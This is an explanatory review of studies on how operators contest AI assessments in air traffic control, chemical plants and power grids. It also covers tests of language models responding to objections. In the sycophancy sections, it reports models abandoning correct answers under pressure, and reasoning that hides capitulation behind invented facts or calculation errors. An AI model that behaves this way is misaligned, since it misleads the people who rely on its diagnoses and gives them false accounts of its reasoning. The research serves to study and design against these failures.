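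The display was less helpful when Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers would have returned to its own navigation, and they couldn't see why. The circles show which traffic affects Hawk's decisions, but not which rule is keeping an instruction in force. Hawk also plans only one clearance ahead, so the display couldn't show a longer plan. The controllers could only look through Hawk's past clearances for a pattern.

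Falcon does have complete plans, and the controllers saw the benefit of them, but one said they were "a lot to interpret". Falcon optimises the selected aircraft's route jointly with those of all the relevant aircraft, so one aircraft may turn because another is climbing. It also defines relevance more broadly than Hawk does, because it includes aircraft that are relevant to the relevant ones. If aircraft A constrains aircraft B, and B constrains aircraft C, Falcon would mark A as relevant to C even if A and C never came near each other. A controller who checked only A and C might call this a mistake when the controller and Falcon were using different definitions of relevance.

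The controllers' trust depended both on whether they could follow the agents' reasoning and on whether the agents controlled traffic competently by professional standards. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may distrust an agent even when its behaviour is transparent and safe.

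The controllers could observe the agents and comment on them, but not correct them. For example, they couldn't remove an aircraft from Hawk's list to see whether Hawk's next clearance changed. The findings are preliminary, and the paper doesn't give the number of controllers or compare their diagnoses with those of controllers who saw no circles. The paper shows that professionals can use such a display to find a specific fault in an assessment, but not how often they would.

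### Grading the agents like trainees

Two Bluebird papers from January 2026 describe how the team tests its agents and makes their decisions traceable. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested the agents Hawk and Falcon on exercises from the basic course that NATS gives trainee controllers. Instructors watched three half-hour runs by each agent and wrote a report on each run. A certified assessor then used the reports to grade four areas of competence.

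| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

The safety grades show that an expert can see risks that a simple score would miss. The assessors commented that no aircraft lost separation under either agent. But NATS teaches trainees to *ensure* separation, which means giving clearances that keep aircraft apart even if nobody issues another instruction. Suppose an agent lets one aircraft climb towards another's level, intending to turn it away in two minutes. If the radio fails in the meantime, the turn never happens. An instructor would fail this agent even though a program that counted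 only lost separations would pass it.

The instructors' criticism changed one of the agents. After the first test, the assessor wrote that Hawk seemed to know about conflicting traffic but made short-term plans that didn't always take in the bigger picture. The developers then altered its rules so that it would identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft ahead of time, and its planning grade rose in the second test, seven months later. The change applied to how Hawk assesses traffic in general, but it required reprogramming and retesting, much like the controlled updates that EASA expects, so it would not have helped a controller who disagreed with Hawk during a shift.

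Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree with each other. They replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors grade each independently. The instructors' agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1, far above what random grading would produce. They were about as consistent in grading agents as trainees.

That is good agreement for such a complex task, but two qualified people could still judge the same run differently. One controller might dispute an agent's clearance while another accepts it. This supports treating even a professional's objection as strong evidence rather than proof.

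The second paper, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), introduces Mallard, a newer agent designed for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided lanes. Before issuing a clearance, Mallard simulates up to an hour of traffic to check whether its plan is safe. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilot responses and a 15-minute loss of radio contact, which addresses the weakness the instructors found in Hawk and Falcon.

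Mallard links every action to the condition that triggers it and to the larger manoeuvre it belongs to. A controller could ask why an aircraft is about to turn, and learn which conflict the turn resolves and what has to happen first. This would give the controller something more specific to object to than a circle around an aircraft. Mallard's behaviour matched expert reasoning in early walkthroughs with UK controllers, and Mallard resolved conflicts in initial tests on simplified scenarios.

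Mallard also repeats its whole cycle of planning and checking every few seconds. A controller's correction would have to change the information each new cycle starts from, or it would fade like the corrected tank level.

### AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

In a series of papers on a simulated formaldehyde plant, people did the work themselves, with or without advice from an AI system, whereas Bluebird's controllers watched an agent do it. For *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues recruited 48 volunteers, 23 who worked without the AI and 25 who worked with it. Most were master's students in chemical engineering who understood the process but had not run a plant.

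Both groups had the same alarm list and on-screen procedures. The AI group also had a box that named the probable fault and listed what to do. The box used an influence diagram, a network of possible causes and their probabilities, extended with the available actions and their costs. The diagram forecast the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and recommended a range for each setting. A second program, trained by trial and error, then picked an exact value. For one fault, the diagram recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour and the second program suggested 5.6. If the second program's value had fallen outside the range, the system would have shown only the range.

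Each volunteer dealt with three faults. The table gives the average time until they took manual control and until they made the adjustment each fault required.

| Fault | Manual control, without AI | Manual control, with AI | Adjustment, without AI | Adjustment, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 276 s | 107 s | 339 s | 259 s |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 267 s | 63 s | 361 s | 155 s |
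| Temperature control fails | 190 s | 117 s | 788 s | 680 s |

The AI group was faster on all six measures, but only three of the differences were statistically significant: both times for the nitrogen fault and the time to take manual control for the pressure fault. The AI helped least with the third fault, which was the most complicated because people had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator made the repair.

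Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the AI also reduced workload, but their evidence is weak. On a standard workload questionnaire, the AI group reported less frustration, but mental demand, time pressure, effort and the overall score did not differ significantly. The AI group also had a lower heart rate, but the difference was only borderline significant.

### Lower situation awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each fault, people rated their own understanding, and the two groups gave similar ratings. During each fault, the researchers also interrupted them with questions about monitoring, planning and intervening. The AI group scored significantly lower on monitoring, intervening and overall. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that this group relied too much on the AI, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but learned more about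 what was happening.

Eye-tracking and software logs give this explanation some support. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), a longer analysis of the experiment, reports that during critical alarms the AI group looked more at the suggestion box than at the procedures. The group also opened fewer of the detailed displays for each part of the plant, where an operator would find evidence against the AI's diagnosis.

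The AI group's lower scores could partly reflect its having fewer alarms, rather than poorer understanding. Across both groups, people who had more alarms tended to score higher on the questions asked during the fault. People who acknowledged the AI's suggestions more often also tended to score higher, which doesn't fit well with the idea that following the AI reduces awareness. These are correlations from an exploratory analysis, so they weaken the over-reliance explanation but don't establish another one.

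The papers are also inconsistent. The abstract of the longer analysis reports that the AI increased situation awareness, but the results section reports that awareness was lower. The longer analysis also reports better overall performance with the AI, while an earlier version, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, reports better overall performance without it. Both report that the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in the two groups. The gain in speed is therefore the most dependable result, but it did not clearly make the plant safer.

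The experiment has a bigger limitation as evidence about how operators contest an assessment. The researchers treated the AI's suggestions as ideal and measured how closely participants followed them. An operator whose awareness has dropped may do very well as long as the advice is right. The harm appears only when the advice is wrong, and the experiment never tested that case. Participants could press a button to acknowledge a suggestion, or ignore it, but they could not tell the AI that its diagnosis was mistaken.

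The AI first attributed the nitrogen fault to a control valve. Ten seconds later it checked again, found that the flow still didn't fit that diagnosis, and identified the failed supply instead. No operator would have corrected it faster, so automatic rechecking may work better than waiting for an objection when the plant's sensors capture the evidence. Operators have more to add when the sensors can't detect the evidence, such as the dry ground under the storage tank.

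### What grid operators can reject and edit

TenneT runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. Operators in one of its control rooms already use an AI tool called GridOptions, so it is a rare chance to study such a tool at work. GridOptions helps them manage congestion, which occurs when power lines can't carry all the electricity people want to send through them. It looks up to 24 hours ahead and suggests ways to reroute power by changing connections at substations.

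TenneT also takes part in AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's framework, which has three modes of interaction.

| Mode | What the AI does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted full human control | Gathers and combines information, and may suggest decisions | Carries out every action |
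| Joint decision-making | Observes, decides and acts alongside the operator, or gives specific advice | Works in parallel with the AI, and can accept, reject or modify its advice |
| Full AI-based control | Performs simple functions on its own | Combines those functions into larger tasks, and steps in after a fault |

GridOptions offers only the framework's first mode. It presents several plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and the operator can choose one or reject them all. This follows Miller's proposal for evaluative AI, but operators can't yet enter their own plan and compare it with the tool's plans. They also can't modify the tool's advice, which is part of the framework's second mode.

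Evidence about plans is also different from evidence about the state of the grid. If all the plans assume the same forecast and the wind drops earlier than expected, the advantages and disadvantages given for every plan will be wrong. An operator who compares them carefully may still choose a plan suited to the forecast conditions rather than the actual ones.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written at TenneT, describes some of the reasons grid operators have to question a forecast or a limit. Operators normally keep enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the failure of any one component. With two parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts, they would send no more than 100 megawatts through the pair. But they may accept up to 120 for a while, and they know that overhead lines tolerate more than underground cables because they cool better.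 They may also leave a predicted overload alone because they expect electricity prices or the weather to relieve it. A tool without this knowledge could recommend switching that an experienced operator considers unnecessary.

Koster observed eight operators over two half-shifts and spoke with four of them. Operators had to piece together information from many separate systems. TenneT's long-term answer is "hypervision", a single interface that would combine these systems, highlight the most important matters and recommend actions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe hypervision as a shift from watching alarms to completing tasks.

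Hypervision would be a kind of layered explanation for the whole control room. Operators could still request the details, but they may not look for them if hypervision ranks a problem too low.

Hypervision is also supposed to let operators give information to the AI. In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) propose how this could work at three points in time. The last column of the table distinguishes contesting an assessment from changing an action.

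| When | What the operator could change | Does it reach the assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Real time, after an outage | The region to search and the time allowed | No, it only narrows the search for a plan |
| Later the same day | The settings at one substation, around which the AI must plan | No, it fixes part of the plan |
| The day before | Which of several forecasts to plan for, and whether a plan made for one also works for another | Partly, because the operator chooses between forecasts but doesn't correct them |

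The proposals sensibly give operators the most influence over the assessment when they have the most time. In real time, operators may have no time to dispute a forecast, and the state of the grid is usually clearer. But a faulty measurement can still distort the AI's assessment, and narrowing the AI's search wouldn't reveal the fault. Operators would also need a way to mark the measurement as suspect and ask for new plans without it.

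These designs are based on two observation sessions in the control room and don't show what operators would do with the extra controls. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that GridOptions must demonstrate its reliability, robustness and explainability before TenneT explores more advanced modes. They give no figures for how often operators accept its plans or how often a rejection turns out to be right. The tool could collect both by recording each rejection with the operator's reason and comparing the forecast with what later happened on the grid.

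### Who catches whose errors in an X-ray experiment

None of these air traffic, plant or grid studies reports a simulator trial in which operators changed the AI's assessment and researchers measured the result. They therefore don't test the capability described in EASA's HF-03, a system that modifies its picture of the situation on request. The simulators could support such a trial. For example, Bluebird's controllers could remove an aircraft from Hawk's list of relevant aircraft, and instructors could grade how the traffic was handled with and without the change.

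*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because the person in charge and the AI could correct each other. One scientist directed a team of AI agents at a US research facility. A lead agent divided the work among others that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results. The team mapped the structure of thin films of nanoparticles in three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours.

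The researchers kept every message and reconstructed who had introduced, caught and fixed each error. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants, counting the scientist and each agent separately. One participant did all three in only 7% to 13% of corrections.

The lead agent introduced about half of the errors and caught many of its own. In the first session, the scientist made 18% of all corrections by catching somebody else's error, and the lead agent made another 18% the same way. In the third session, the figures were 18% and 22%. In the second, they were 8% and 25%, while the specialist agents accounted for 42%. The lead agent had a smaller working memory in that session, and the software condensed its record of the conversation 21 times. The specialist agents often had to correct what it said about their programs. An AI controller's assessment can therefore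 get worse during a shift because the controller loses information it was given earlier.

The scientist tended to notice that a result looked wrong, and the agents then found the cause in the code. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements that could be as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct, but the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the measurement points then found and fixed the fault. The lead agent had checked the command rather than its effect, as an operator would by recording a valve as open because the command to open it had been sent.

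The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes. The scientist gave them the wrong data folder, a value that was off by a factor of ten, and the standard figure for the distance between the sample and the detector. The agent that analysed the data showed that this distance was inaccurate by using measurements of a calibration material, which the scientist could check. If an operator insists that a tank's transmitter has drifted, the controller could likewise ask for a dipstick measurement before it discards the reading.

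These percentages cover only the errors that somebody caught. The scientist may have missed others, and the agents may have accepted wrong corrections that nobody noticed. The study covers a single scientist, and AI models did most of the labelling. Two models from another company confirmed 79% to 94% of the sampled chains of events, and a human annotator confirmed 62% to 86%. Most corrections still involved several participants when the researchers counted only the chains that both outside models had confirmed.

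Changes also took time. The scientist requested 23 changes to how the experiment ran, such as a new goal or a different model of measurement noise. The typical change affected its first measurement 22 minutes after the request. That was fast for the laboratory, where complex changes had sometimes waited months for the next session. It would be too slow for the storage tank, where an unnecessary inflow would cause an overflow in about 20 minutes. But many of the scientist's requests needed new code, and an operator who only wants to mark a transmitter as faulty shouldn't have to wait for code to be written.

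## Tests of how language models respond to objections

The X-ray experiment did not allow a count of the wrong corrections that its AI agents accepted. Researchers can count such mistakes by asking a language model a question whose answer they already know, telling it that its answer is wrong and having it answer again. Several plant prototypes put a language model between the operator and the diagnosis, so the model's response to an objection could determine whether contesting the assessment improves it.

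### Cave rate and correction rate

The cave rate is the share of right answers that a model abandons when challenged, and the correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. Neither rate means much alone, because a model that never changes its answers has a perfect cave rate of 0% but also a correction rate of 0%.

Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. SycEval, a 2025 test by Fanous and colleagues, applied the term to changes of answer both from right to wrong ("regressive") and from wrong to right ("progressive"). *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark, gives SycEval's overall rate as nearly 58%, with most of the changes progressive. An operator would welcome many of those changes. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) criticise SycEval for not separating justified changes from capitulation. They score resistance to pressure and response to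 evidence under separate rules.

### Giving the model room to reason

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both rates on four small open models. Each model first chose one of four options without reasoning. Lee always responded with the same challenge, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", then let the model write a reply and read its final choice. Replies were limited to 96, 256 or 1,024 tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). The questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions in many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science.

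| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right at first | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
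| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

With short replies, the challenge left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With long replies, accuracy improved significantly in all three Qwen settings in the table, because the correction rate rose far more than the cave rate. Reaching the token limit seems to be harmful in itself. Even with 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 39% of its right answers when its reply hit the limit, compared with 12% when it finished. Harder questions probably also take longer replies, which could explain some of this difference.

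Lee didn't test what happens if a model reasons for as long without being told it is wrong. Since the first answers came without reasoning, much of the gain may be due to the reasoning rather than the challenge. A controller that already reasons before giving a diagnosis could gain less from being challenged.

The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and chose from four options. The challenge contained no information, whereas an operator's objection usually includes something specific, such as that the ground is dry.

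### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *c* the correction rate and *k* the cave rate. The model starts with a share 1 − *a* of wrong answers and repairs a fraction *c* of them. It also abandons a fraction *k* of its right answers, so

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, this is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136 = 0.147 − 0.090 = 0.057, which equals the observed gain of 5.7 points.

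Gains and losses balance when (1 − a)c = ak, which gives a = c / (c + k). At the same rates, a is 0.432 / 0.568, or 76%, so challenging every answer helps only if the model is right less than 76% of the time.

Suppose a controller is right 95% of the time and has these same rates. Its accuracy would change by 0.05 × 0.432 − 0.95 × 0.136 = −0.108, a loss of about 11 points. The rates might not carry over, since models may keep their answers more often on tasks they find easy. With Qwen3-4B's rates on ARC, the loss would be about 1 point.

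However, the rule applies only to the diagnoses that operators challenge, and they don't challenge all of them. Suppose that 50 of a controller's 1,000 diagnoses are wrong, and operators object to 40 of those and to 95 of the 950 correct ones. With the MMLU rates, the controller fixes about 17 wrong diagnoses and abandons about 13 correct ones, a small net gain. If operators object to 190 correct diagnoses instead, the controller abandons about 26, and the objections do more harm than good. Explanations that help operators object to wrong diagnoses rather than correct ones could therefore matter as much as how often the model fixes or abandons its answers when challenged.

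### Doubt, rival answers and evidence

Models respond differently to a challenge depending on whether it simply expresses doubt, names another answer or supplies evidence. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models against a control that replayed the same conversation without the objection. On moral questions, how much a model moved when a user stated the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to how much it moved when a user merely disputed the answer (the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.01). GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the control after a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often after a mild expression of doubt.

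SycEval's objections escalate from plain disagreement to a claim of expertise, an invented justification and a fake citation. It reports that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than after it. But at the two weakest levels, only the early objection names a rival answer, as Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, so the comparison mixes the effect of timing with the effect of naming an answer. They found that naming a rival answer increased how often models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and wording. When both the early and late objections named one, models gave in more often to the late objection in three of five tests.

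*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models trained as assistants abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones when the objection named an alternative. An operator who says "it's the transmitter" may therefore lead the controller to drop a well-founded diagnosis of a leak without offering any observation.

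Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested how four small models responded to pressure and to evidence. When the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models abandoned 17% to 74% of their right answers, averaged across four sets of questions. When a reference note supplied relevant evidence, they corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers. But when the same note began "I think", as if it were the user's own claim, they corrected only 40% to 56%. So models can yield to a user who offers no evidence, and they can also discount good evidence because it comes from the user.

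Giving a reason for an objection can also mislead a model. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open models that several other models all disagreed with them. On MMLU questions they had answered correctly, the models switched to the group's wrong answer 22.8% of the time. Adding a one-line reason for the wrong answer raised this rate to 24.9%, while a show of certainty lowered it to 18.6%.

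A model's cave rate depends so much on the wording of the objections that a single figure is of little use. Two studies tested OLMo 3 7B before and after preference training, the stage that teaches a model which of two responses is better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 11 challenges to multiple-choice answers and found that the cave rate rose from 12% to 32%. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used SycEval's escalating objections to free-form answers and found a rise from 61% to 64%. Preference training therefore looks like a major cause of caving in the first study but a minor one in the second.

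### Claims of authority

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models the findings from 1,035 medical cases and asked for a diagnosis. They then presented a wrong diagnosis, with no new findings, as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbours without medical training. Every model's accuracy fell after the clinicians' version, by 4.6 to 38.2 points.

Part of this gap came from other differences in the wording. When Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the source, GPT-5 mini's final accuracy was 65% when the source was described as a clinician and 72% when it was described as a neighbour. That 7-point gap is about half the model's gap on the largest set of cases in the main experiment.

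Accuracy rose when more members of a five-clinician panel supported the right diagnosis, and some deference to experts is sensible. But the models had already seen all the findings, and a clinician's job title added no new ones. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that deference increased steadily with the stated expertise of the person endorsing an answer, and that reasoning models were about as susceptible as others. In a plant, a supervisor's mistaken objection could do more damage than a trainee's, even if both see the same dry ground.

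### When resisting pressure becomes stubbornness

Training or instructing a model to hold its ground often makes it worse at accepting corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested frontier models with suggested answers, half of them wrong and half right. Claude Opus 5 looked more robust than Claude Sonnet 5 but was also much harder to correct. It adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures rose to 27% and 98%.

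Shapira and colleagues also told models that only a private grader would see the answer. A user's false claim affected the answers about as much as it did when the user would see them, so a tendency to please the user can't fully explain the effect. They argue that giving in to a false claim is a failure of the same process that lets models use new information.

Attempts to make models cave less can also make them less likely to accept valid corrections. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist pressure, which lowered its cave rate on a fact-checking dataset by 33 points but also lowered its correction rate by about 50 points when it was given evidence. Hussain and Nielbo found that "reflection", the strongest of the published methods they tested, raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 8 percentage points but lowered the share of the group's correct answers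 that models accepted by 15 points. Lee instructed Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. With short replies, this had no measurable effect on either rate.

### Whether reasoning reduces caving or hides it

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate answers with step-by-step reasoning in six older models. Each question came with a wrong suggestion, sometimes attributed to a Stanford professor. On questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly without the suggestion, reasoning reduced the share of answers that followed the professor from 77% to 44%. The share fell from 22% to 12% for o3-mini but rose from 16% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

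Reasoning also hid some of the remaining cases in which models gave in. Feng and colleagues found replies that reached the suggested answer through calculation errors, invented facts or contradictions. Such a reply would look to an operator as if the model had genuinely re-examined the question.

Huang and Zhang found both kinds of response on arithmetic problems. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often worked through the problem again. When it did, at least 85% of its final answers were correct under most of the polite challenges. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. In one case it said it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a new wrong value.

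The benefit of reasoning seems to depend on whether the model can work out the answer from the information it has. In Hussain and Nielbo's study, reasoning improved both resistance to wrong answers and acceptance of right ones, but only in subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer. On hard science questions and factual recall, it improved one but worsened the other. Similarly, more reasoning can't replace a dipstick measurement at the storage tank.

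### Frontier models diagnosing a chemical plant

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) reports the test closest to control-room conditions. Seven current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, diagnosed 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant. They chose between normal operation and five faults, first alone and then with the diagnosis of a statistical program trained on data from the plant.

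The models alone were right 65% of the time. With the program's diagnosis they reached 77%, but the program alone reached 83%. Always choosing correctly between their own answer and the program's would have given 93%. In 295 cases the models alone were wrong and the program was right, and the models failed to use its diagnosis in 140 of them. They gave up only 15 of the 99 right answers that the program contradicted.

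Rejecting valid corrections was therefore a bigger problem here than giving up right answers, but models differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the program's corrections but kept only 25% of its own right answers when the program was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its right answers but accepted no corrections.

Kim then tried two changes to the instructions:

| What the model received | Corrections missed | Right answers lost | Accuracy |
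|---|---|---|---|
| The program's diagnosis | 47% | 15% | 77% |
| The same, with an instruction to decide which source the evidence supports | 55% | 6% | 76% |
| The same instruction, with the model's own earlier diagnosis | 73% | 0% | 72% |

With more reasoning effort, four of the models were 5 points more accurate on their own, but they did not clearly get better at combining the two sources. In a separate test on machine bearings, wrong advice overturned right answers about 25 points less often when the data included the vibration frequencies that particular faults produce. Merely regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem did not help in this way.

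The outside diagnosis came from a program, and the instructions called it a prior rather than physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. The results may not apply to an operator who reports something the sensors can't detect, but they show that strong models can handle disagreement badly on a realistic diagnostic task. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), which uses structural engineering problems, models differed more in resisting a student's wrong objections than in solving the problems, so a buyer can't infer one skill from the other.

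### Designing the exchange

The tests give another reason to ask operators what they observed rather than what they concluded. An operator who says "dipstick reads 5.0 m" gives evidence, while one who says "it's the transmitter" mainly gives a rival answer. Saying where the information came from may also help. Shapira and colleagues found that a user who reported a lookup tool's result influenced most models nearly as much as the tool itself did. But the tests used scripted messages, so they don't show that operators would give better objections when asked.

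The diagnosis program in *OperAItor* (2026), a system for running chemical processes, lists evidence for and against each possible fault, along with checks an operator could make to tell the faults apart. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) treats a user's unverified explanation as a possible cause to investigate, not as evidence for that cause.

The controller also needs enough time to re-examine the diagnosis. Lee's results support this for small models, but Kim's suggest that extra reasoning won't be enough for larger ones. In either case, a length limit shouldn't cut the re-examination short.

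Plants should record what changed and why, but the record could cause problems if the controller rereads it. In Kim's test, models that saw their own earlier diagnosis missed more corrections. Huang and Zhang found that a full written derivation helped Sonnet 4.6 keep a right answer, but a flawed derivation could also help it keep a wrong one. It might be safer to keep the record for people, have the model diagnose the fault again from the evidence and the operator's observation, and then compare the two diagnoses. These studies did not test this approach with operators.

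The display should show separately whether the assessment has changed, because the wording of a reply can mislead. OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies on MMLU with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only 20% of its correct answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) similarly finds that models mix agreement with disagreement when they correct users' false claims. An operator who reads "You're right" might stop watching the tank while the controller still acts as if it were leaking.

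Before relying on such a system, a plant could test it on faults from the plant's own records, with both right and wrong objections from people of different ranks. The test would need a fair number of trials. Even if the controller kept its diagnosis in all 30 trials where it was right, the true rate at which it gives up correct diagnoses after an objection could still be almost 10%.

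## Incidents in which operators had to correct an automated picture

The 2003 North American blackout, Lufthansa flight 1829 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved conventional automation, which followed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. The cases are still relevant to AI controllers because in each one a false picture of the process persisted while somebody had evidence against it. Official investigators later established what people knew and could do, and when, often to the second. They could usually trace a wrong action to one input and one rule, which would be harder with a trained neural network.

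### A grid model with the wrong lines in service

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across much of the north-eastern United States and into Canada. MISO, the Midwest's grid operator, was responsible for monitoring the region's grid and warning utilities of trouble. It relied on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements from part of the grid with a model of which lines are in service to estimate the voltages and power flows everywhere else. A contingency analysis program then used the estimate to work out whether the grid could survive losing another line or power station.

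The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation report, gives the following sequence.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The estimator's results stop matching the measurements, because its model includes a line that is out of service |
| 13:00 | After a correction to the line's status, an analyst gets a good estimate by running the program manually |
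| 13:07 | The contingency analysis works too, and the analyst goes to lunch, having forgotten to switch the automatic runs back on |
| 14:02 | Another line, Stuart-Atlanta, touches a tree and trips, but the model still has it in service |
| About 14:40 | Staff discover that the estimator isn't running and restart the automatic runs, but it can't find a solution |
| 15:09 | An engineer suspects Stuart-Atlanta, but an operator wrongly says that the line is in service |
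| About 15:30 | The operator phones PJM, the neighbouring grid operator, and learns that the line is out |
| 15:41 | With the line's status corrected, the contingency analysis works again |
| 16:04 | Both programs are back in full automatic operation |
| 16:06 | The loss of another line starts the uncontrollable cascade |

The estimator normally ran every five minutes. If the analyst had switched the automatic runs back on, the first run after 14:02 would probably have failed by 14:07 and shown that something was wrong. The unfinished correction therefore delayed the discovery by about half an hour. The operator's mistake added another 20 minutes, during which the engineer kept trying to find a solution with the line in service, until a phone call corrected the mistake.

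Those minutes mattered because a major line near Cleveland failed at 15:05, after which the local grid could not safely withstand certain further failures. The task force concluded that by about 15:46 only cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the blackout, and that even this may have been too late.

Working tools might not have prevented the blackout. MISO considered both programs still under development. The task force also reports that the contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, which is hard to reconcile with its account that the program was not working. If the program did list that many violations, the important warnings would have been easy to miss.

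The estimator could not reconcile the measured flows with a model that included a dead line, so MISO's staff knew that part of the assessment was wrong before anyone objected to it. They still had to find the line to correct, because the mismatch did not identify it. The storage tank's controller has no such mismatch to reveal an error, because a leak and a drifting transmitter both fit its readings.

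The first correction, made by hand, fixed the estimate for the moment but also left the underlying fault in place. The estimator had the wrong status for the first line because nobody had yet set up the automatic link that should have supplied it. Stuart-Atlanta had no link either, so the same error came back with that line.

### Operators who rejected the correction

At FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose line failures set off the cascade, the operators themselves had the false picture. The utility's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and the operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing important had changed. The rest of the system was still collecting mostly valid data, so they could have found the failed lines by searching their screens, but they had no reason to.

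Several callers gave FirstEnergy's operators reasons to doubt their alarm software. At 14:32, the neighbouring utility AEP called about a FirstEnergy line that had tripped and reconnected. The operator had received no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Calls from a nuclear plant, MISO and PJM also contained clues. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the software.

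The operators were in the position an AI controller would be in during a dispute. They were confident in their assessment and discounted reports that contradicted it. Checking one of those reports against the actual state of the line would have exposed the alarm failure, but they checked the reports only against the alarms.

FirstEnergy's computer staff also made an incomplete repair. The server running the alarms failed at 14:41, and its backup failed at 14:54. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main server, saw that all the expected programs were running and concluded they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program was still frozen, and they didn't ask the control room whether alarms were coming through. The lead agent in Luthra and colleagues' X-ray experiment made a similar mistake when it confirmed a setting without looking at the measurements.

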